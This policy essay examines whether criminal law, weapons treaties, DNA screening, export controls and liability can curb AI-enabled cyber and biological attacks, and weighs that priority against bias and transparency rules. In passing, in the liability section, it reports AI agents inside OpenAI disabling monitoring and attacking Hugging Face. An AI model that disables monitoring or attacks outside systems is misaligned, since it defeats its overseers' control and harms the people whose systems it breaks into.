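Prosecutors may still try to extend the law. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, accusing it of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

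#### Why the threat of prison may not be enough

Punishment deters people who expect the police to catch them. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial, because China does not hand over its officers. The suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code in 2025 has as little reason to fear prosecution, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack has even less.

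Criminal law has always had these weaknesses. Society could tolerate them partly because few people had the skill to do great damage. If AI lets more people attempt an attack, more attacks will occur even if the law prevents the same share of them as before, and punishing an attacker doesn't stop an epidemic that has already started.

### The weapons treaties ban the weapon, not the help

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each member must also prohibit and prevent this on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is similar. Both bans depend on purpose, so a new toxin designed with a protein-design model is illegal as a weapon even if it appears on no list.

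The treaties bind governments but not terrorists. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers much of that gap by requiring every country to ban private groups from making such weapons and to control the materials.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that only a few countries have updated their biosecurity laws to cover synthetic DNA as well as natural pathogens. Singapore's export law covers synthetic DNA, but its law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens.

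The two conventions differ most in how compliance is checked. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared plants, and in 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Its routine inspections concentrate on listed chemicals, so inspectors are less likely to detect a new compound designed by an AI system.

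The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

Neither convention requires a country to find out what an AI model can do. A government could comply in good faith while a company on its territory published the weights of a model that gives expert help with pathogens. No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to outlaw hacking, which again leaves enforcement to the police.

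### DNA suppliers can stop an attacker before the weapon exists

An AI model can design a virus, but someone has to turn the design into physical DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from a company, and some print it themselves on a benchtop machine. To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports an order it can't explain.

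In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The paper describes synthesis as the main chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

| Place | Who must screen | Does it bind in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | Partly; full force in October 2027 |
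| California | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines, under the bill's May text | Enacted in September; probably applies from January 2027 |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | No, still a proposal |
| United Kingdom | Suppliers, machine makers and customers | No, the guidance is voluntary |

#### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaced a 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's requirements. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic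 code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

NIST will test the screening tools by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which is an improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

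The policy does not apply to people who receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That may understate the problem, since terrorists are unlikely to seek federal grants. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may screen everyone for simplicity, but suppliers that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

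王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes other gaps that experts found in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned that an attacker could order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has less than a year to do a great deal of work, with no guaranteed funding. Esvelt still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder, and even imperfect screening can stop a novice.

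AI could weaken list-based screening, which looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. A protein-design model might propose a toxin that works in the same way but has a different sequence, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that such designs may quickly make list-based rules obsolete. Regulators would have to keep testing screeners against AI-made designs, as NTI wants Congress to require. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers, but neither has passed.

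#### California, Europe and Britain

California acted before Congress on gene synthesis. Its law was complete on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The May version barred suppliers and machine makers from selling unless they followed the federal framework of September 2024, and excluded any later version of that framework, according to California Assembly's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). If the final law kept that wording, it covers private buyers whom the federal policy misses, but applies a standard that the federal government replaced five weeks later.

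The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act for neglecting the risk of bioweapons. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

Britain's October 2024 screening guidance tells suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Nobody enforces the guidance. In August 2026, ministers were considering a law, and one option was to amend existing legislation to require screening (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)).

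National rules can have some effect abroad. US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want their business have a reason to screen orders. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already say they do, but an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't.

### Export controls work until the weights are public

In a law review article, Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal restrictions on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. They apply before any harm occurs, because the exporter must first get a licence. For AI, they could cover a model's weights, the chips that train and run it, or remote access.

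**Weights.** In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, according to *The open weight paradox*. The exemption was deliberate and in line with US export rules, which generally don't apply to software that anyone can already obtain. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

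**Chips.** Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the details several times. These controls can slow a rival developer, but they do much less to stop an attacker, who only has to run a model. AISI's tests showed that this can be cheap. The controls also haven't kept Chinese models far behind in hacking skill.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the main example of a control on remote access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company shut out every customer because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The control worked, but it also took the models away from American hospitals and banks that might have used them to find flaws in their own systems.

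Khawam argues that once a model's weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The published file is no longer one. The remaining chokepoints are things an attacker or a rival still can't copy for free, such as the unpublished weights of the next model and large numbers of advanced chips. Companies that host open models for paying customers are another candidate, since many people don't own the hardware to run a large model.

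Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reaches part of the same conclusion from a free-market position. It recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. A host can see suspicious requests and close the account. But a determined group can rent ordinary servers or buy a few machines, and a host in another country may not cooperate.

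Strict controls can also backfire. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the danger. For example, a company might hesitate to let its best biosecurity tester examine a model if that person isn't American, because sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States.

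### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it, and it applies to AI without any new statute. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His two main claims are that OpenAI's promises about safety deceived the public, and that developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards is a public nuisance because it puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

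A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to everyone, such as public health or safety. The theory suits this case because the state doesn't have to find a large group of injured people first or prove criminal intent. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The first argument is factually fair, as *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. But that argument may not help OpenAI in court, because a danger the whole industry knew about is easier to foresee.

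Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. California used it against companies that had promoted lead paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance verdict against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could make a similar argument, though its agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had bought them.

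Bonta wants the company to give up its profits from the practices at issue, and wants a judge to order it to change them. The order matters as much as the money. It would come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could prevent another attack and apply to testing inside the company, which most AI laws barely cover.

Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. If such disclosures lead to lawsuits, other companies may investigate or publish less, unless the law already requires them to report.

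#### Suing over a customer's attack

Cases with a malicious user will be harder. If a criminal uses the exploit-finding model to shut down a hospital, the developer will blame the criminal, and the hospital will have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented it. The hospital can't rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims sue attackers but expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

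Florida has brought a wider set of claims over harm to users, including negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The case may show how courts treat a developer when a customer's own decision comes between the chatbot and the harm.

### Can damages deter a catastrophe?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make developers liable for what they build. This is sensible for moderate harms, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them and usually knows better than a regulator how to do so. The argument fails when the damages would exceed the company's total assets.

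Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk from its model. The model could cause either of two accidents.

| | Large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The most the developer can pay | $20 billion | $50 billion |
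| Developer's expected loss per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| What the safeguard saves the developer | $500 million | $25 million |

In both cases, the public loses the same amount on average and the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer gains from buying it only in the first case. In the second, the developer would spend $200 million to save $25 million. If victims of the catastrophe had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the saving would fall to $12.5 million.

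This assumes that the company acts only on financial calculation. Executives also care about their reputations, and they and their families would live through the same epidemic as everyone else. These motives give them some reason to be careful, but they don't come from liability law.

Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less for safer models. In this example, though, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the cover reached $400 billion, and no insurer is likely to offer one company that much.

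Courts could instead impose large penalties for near misses, while the developer can still pay. If the developer had one near miss every ten years, each would have to cost it about $9.5 billion to make up for the part of the catastrophe that it could never pay for. If a near miss did only $5 million of damage, the penalty would be 1,900 times the harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional, so penalties this large would probably need a statute.

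Liability law is least effective against developers with little to lose, such as a start-up with $30 million in the bank or a foreign company that American courts cannot force to pay damages. Either can publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### Which controls act before the harm?

| Control | When it acts | Help against cyberattacks | Help against biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
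| Criminal law | Mostly afterwards, though police can stop a plot they discover | Yes, if they can reach the attacker | Yes, with the same limit |
| Weapons treaties | Before, through national bans and chemical inspections | None | Strong on paper, but nobody inspects for biological weapons |
| DNA screening | Before | None | Biological only, and most private buyers escape it |
| Export controls | Before, until the weights are public | Some | Some |
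| Liability | Afterwards, though a court order can prevent a repeat | Yes, for harms a company can afford | Little for a catastrophe |

An attacker who wants a pathogen still has to obtain materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them even if there are no AI laws and the attacker runs the model on a private machine. A ransomware attack requires no such purchase, so under these older laws, once someone has downloaded a capable open-weight model, only a hospital's own security staff can stop that person from breaking into its network.

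## Should lawmakers put offensive capability ahead of bias and transparency?

In The Regulatory Review, Frazier argues that legislators should turn most of their attention to biological, cyber and autonomous threats. His argument depends on two premises: that threats AI makes newly possible matter more than old ones it makes worse, and that existing law can handle the old ones with modest changes. The gaps in existing law alone don't justify this priority, because every legislature has other problems to deal with.

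Frazier wants Congress to supervise access to biological design tools, require adversarial testing of autonomous systems, and put hardware limits on the riskiest ones. He also wants Congress to fund better biodefence and the protection of critical infrastructure. He would leave "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and health care scheduling software, to existing laws.

### Does it matter whether a threat is new?

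AI has produced some things that anyone would call new. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists recently showed that AI can help produce novel viruses. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography that were apparently unknown before.

But Frazier also counts a capability as new when it spreads from a few powerful organisations to many people, which makes his categories harder to separate. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that making a realistic fake photograph used to take a lot of time, even with Photoshop. Now a teenager can make one of a classmate in minutes. Criminal gangs, however, were shutting down hospitals with ransomware long before AI could write it. By Frazier's test, much cybercrime is a familiar problem that AI makes worse, while fake intimate images are arguably new.

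Frazier treats privacy as a hard case. Privacy law mostly assumes that people choose what to share, but AI can infer an illness from someone's searches, combine a shop's records with travel data, or predict that a relationship is in trouble. Frazier calls this a "genuine threshold breach", because the person never agreed to share what the AI inferred. Later in the essay, though, he lists privacy with bias and deepfakes as "familiar regulatory territory". One of his examples is also not new, since The New York Times reported in 2012 that the retailer Target was already working out which customers were pregnant from what they bought.

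He concedes that reasonable people could classify privacy either way, and he offers the test only as a guide. That is fair, but if privacy fits both categories, a committee with one free week can't use the test to choose between working on data brokers and working on malware.

Newness is also a poor measure of harm. If AI made possible a new kind of attack that cost $1 billion a year, and also added $20 billion a year to losses from ordinary fraud, the test would put the smaller problem first. Frazier couldn't justify that order by saying fraud is already illegal, because hacking and making bioweapons are illegal too. A better argument for putting pathogens first is that they could do enormous and permanent damage, whether or not the danger is new.

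### Can existing law handle bias and manipulation?

Existing discrimination law can sometimes deal with biased hiring software. In May 2025 a US federal judge let applicants over 40 bring a joint age discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. A tutoring company accused of rejecting older applicants settled its case, but the evidence came from one applicant. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, she was rejected immediately, applied again the next day with a more recent date of birth and an otherwise identical application, and was offered an interview. Few people run that test, which is a good reason to require audits and notices.

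Discrimination by a chatbot is even harder to notice. The National Fair Housing Alliance found that leading commercial language models recommended different areas to homebuyers of different races and steered Black buyers towards places with fewer economic opportunities. US law has banned racial steering in housing since 1968, but a buyer can't see what the chatbot would have told a buyer of another race.

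Existing law can also become weaker. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FTC warned that companies that design chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could be breaking the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and suggested that complying with Colorado's anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability. Frazier expects consumer protection law to protect people from boring AI, but the FTC, which enforces that law, proposed using it against efforts to reduce bias.

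Civil rights advocates therefore want states to keep writing their own rules. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports their concern that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI. In testimony to a House committee, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) listed "harms we witness today", including consumer manipulation, abusive working conditions and threats to democracy. Senator Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* also focuses on "the harms AI poses today". Its six headings cover workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centres and sharing AI's wealth, but not weapons or cyberattacks. Frazier is therefore right that some legislators have other priorities.

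The evidence for present harms such as bias is stronger than the evidence for warnings about bioweapons. Researchers can count rejected applicants and compare the advice a chatbot gives different buyers, whereas the largest biology trial did not show that AI helped novices. But if lawmakers wait for equally good evidence about an engineered epidemic, they will not have it until one happens. Offensive capabilities are also already causing harm, because attackers have used AI in cyberattacks on banks and government agencies.

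### Who benefits from a focus on security?

Some critics distrust the people who warn about catastrophe. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls AI executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection, because they describe an existential threat while suggesting that someone else should prevent it. In November 2026, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded to an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer by saying that the company was "trying to advocate for policies for its own benefit" (AI Now Institute, *Press Archives*). Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment.

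A developer's warning about hacking skills can be true even if the developer profits from it. AISI and CAISI, which have no models to sell, found the same skills that the developers describe. The profit motive matters more when a company proposes the remedy. Hashim thinks that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns and could prevent stronger regulation later.

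Frazier similarly complains that broad AI rules favour large companies because small ones can't afford compliance departments. But any rule with a fixed cost has this problem, including the ones he proposes. If supervising access to a protein-design tool cost $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $10 million, and 0.02% for a company with sales of $10 billion.

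Security rules can also hide decisions from the public. Frazier proposes a classified database of possible AI-designed biological threats and a classified programme for sharing intelligence with infrastructure operators. Publishing either would help attackers, but governments can also keep things secret unnecessarily, as the White House did with its procedure for testing models. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

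Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, argue that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They also quote an argument for the FRONTIER Act, that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Congress could regulate offensive capabilities by passing that bill, without handing all of AI governance to the intelligence agencies.

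### Using disclosure to find dangerous models

Frazier's list of familiar concerns includes rules "mandating disclosures about AI use and capabilities". Disclosing use does little about malware, but if developers must disclose capabilities, a government can learn that a model writes working exploits. Officials might not otherwise find out until someone used one. Even with the compulsory testing that Frazier wants, Congress would learn nothing if developers kept the results to themselves.

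Incident reports matter for the same reason. The public didn't learn of the attack on RubyGems for about four months. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon for cyber tasks grows by about 80% in that time. Officials who draft rules without such reports are relying on outdated information about what models do.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments that drop safety rules to win an AI race, as many believe they must, gain only a brief lead because rival countries catch up within months, while the loss of protection lasts longer. Abiri also treats transparency as part of national security. Disclosure duties, checks on where media came from, and liability help against cyberattacks and disinformation, and model evaluations and DNA screening help limit the spread of biological weapons. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI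 Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft relied heavily on this approach. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have subjected the largest developers to outside audits twice a year, required them to report critical incidents, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. A safety group still complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported. An audit can reveal a dangerous capability, but someone also needs the power to act on the finding.

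### Preparing society to withstand attacks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want more effort put into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their essay announces a research organisation and builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

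The "quadrant" comes from a chart with two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether slow-moving people and organisations will hold back its effects. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They think many AI executives ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. Other people treat today's institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them, but Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could speed up drug testing, since even a drug developed with AI can spend years in trials before it reaches patients.

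Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. The evidence on cyberattacks supports them. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a hospital that relies on developers to keep hacking tools away from criminals will soon need another defence. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Testers can easily check whether an exploit works, so AI should keep getting better at hacking quickly.

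Resilience has more in common with Frazier's programme than the two essays suggest. His plans for vaccine capacity, pathogen detection and backup systems for infrastructure would help against an attack whether or not it involved AI, and they require nothing of AI developers.

Pathogens are harder to prepare for than malware. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because physical defences don't improve as fast as computing. A software company can send a fix to a million machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Scharfman and Strahle still recommend building defences, including ways to delay an attack and detect it early.

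Few specialists in biological threats would rely on recovery alone. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on detecting an outbreak, working out who caused it, and responding. But its plan starts with prevention, which includes addressing the risks of general-purpose models, controlling biological data and tools, and screening DNA. Such a resilience programme would still need rules for AI developers.

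### When is it worth restricting a capability?

A restriction that stops attackers usually hinders honest users too. Anderljung and Hazell named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in 2023, when AI-written malware was often crude. They observe that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by limiting the damage or punishing the offender, partly because it is easier to tell who meant harm after they have acted. They think a government should restrict the capability itself when these later measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted.

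They measure the tradeoff by multiplying two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- **Targetedness ratio:** the percentage by which the restriction cuts the harm, divided by the percentage by which it cuts the benefit. (The paper's wording turns this fraction upside down, but its equation has it this way up.)

The product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above 1, the harm prevented outweighs the benefit lost, before counting the cost of running the restriction.

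Suppose 20,000 security teams use the exploit-finding model and each gains $10,000 a year from it, while 100 criminals each use it to do $1 million of damage. Legitimate use is worth $200 million and misuse costs $100 million, so the value ratio is 0.5.

| Restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill from the model | $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 |
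| Give the skill only to vetted users | $80 million | $20 million | 4 |
| The same, if half of the blocked criminals use another model | $40 million | $20 million | 2 |
| The same, if nine in ten do | $8 million | $20 million | 0.4 |

Removing hacking skill from AI models does more harm than good, because every defender loses it too. Vetting users works well at first, but it stops being worthwhile once most criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a vetting rule for a given level of hacking skill might need to expire within a year, and defenders would have to use that time to fix their software.

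For biology, the result depends mostly on the probability that a model contributes to an epidemic, which nobody knows. Suppose the protein-design model is worth $500 million a year to medicine and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so even withdrawing the model would pass the test, with a result of 2. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the result falls to 0.2 and withdrawal fails. Vetting would be easier to justify at either probability, because most laboratories could keep using the model.

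Anderljung and Hazell reached similar conclusions about toxic molecules and phishing emails. Restrictions can't stop everyone from designing toxic molecules, since researchers generated 40,000 of them with a 2015 laptop and public data. Anderljung and Hazell still favour keeping models that can do this on the developer's servers, blocking the most toxic results, and letting approved researchers apply for them, because fewer people could then do harm. For phishing emails, they put more weight on scanning incoming mail, because a filter on the model can't easily distinguish a phishing email from an advertisement.

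*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), like the FRONTIER Act that grew out of it, weighs a whole model's benefits against its risks and doesn't address whether to target specific capabilities. A model that drafts letters for millions of people could pass easily even if its hacking skill alone did more harm than good.

### Do the two aims compete?

The calculation for the exploit-finding model is the same whether or not New York City audits hiring software. Lawmakers have to choose between regulating offensive capability and regulating bias and transparency only if both need the same limited time, staff or money.

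State legislatures have found time for both. California's governor has signed laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography as well as on frontier safety. New York's law on AI in advertising took effect in June 2026, and Illinois legislators passed a bill on transparency in the largest models in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress has less time, but its AI bills are held up waiting for a House floor vote. None of the 11 that Saxena counted had reached the floor by mid-September, so dropping a bill on bias in committee would not have guaranteed a vote on one about weapons. In Europe, the high-risk rules were delayed while the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, but the stated reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards and national authorities.

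There is little public evidence on regulators' staff. Work on bias and work on offensive capability require somewhat different people, since a lawyer who investigates biased lending can't simply start testing malware. The two are more likely to compete for staff within a single office. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and also enforces civil rights law. A long case against a company with OpenAI's resources could easily take lawyers away from other work.

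Spending on compliance with the two sets of rules probably overlaps less. Bias rules mostly affect employers, lenders and the firms that sell them software, while the heaviest duties in California and New York apply to frontier AI developers with annual revenue above about $500 million. A company subject to both can usually afford both. Frazier's concern about small firms is a reason to make bias rules cheaper to follow, but the savings would not fund malware tests at any company.

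Some campaigners also work on both sets of issues. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about catastrophic AI risk, joined more than 40 organisations in a letter about workers' rights and discrimination, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Public Citizen, whose testimony concentrated on present harms, signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards on frontier AI. The AI Now Institute studies both accountability and cyber risks, and its *Research Archives* include a July 2026 study of how defensive AI agents can magnify cyber risks.

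The aims could still conflict if a preemption deal in Congress gave companies relief from state bias laws in return for federal rules on weapons. The June draft would have overridden only state laws on developing AI models, so it put SB 53 at greater risk than Colorado's law on automated decisions. In May 2025 the House passed a much broader measure, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. The ban would probably have blocked both states' laws, and it offered no federal rule on hacking or hiring in return. Abiri notes that its supporters warned of losing the AI race to China.
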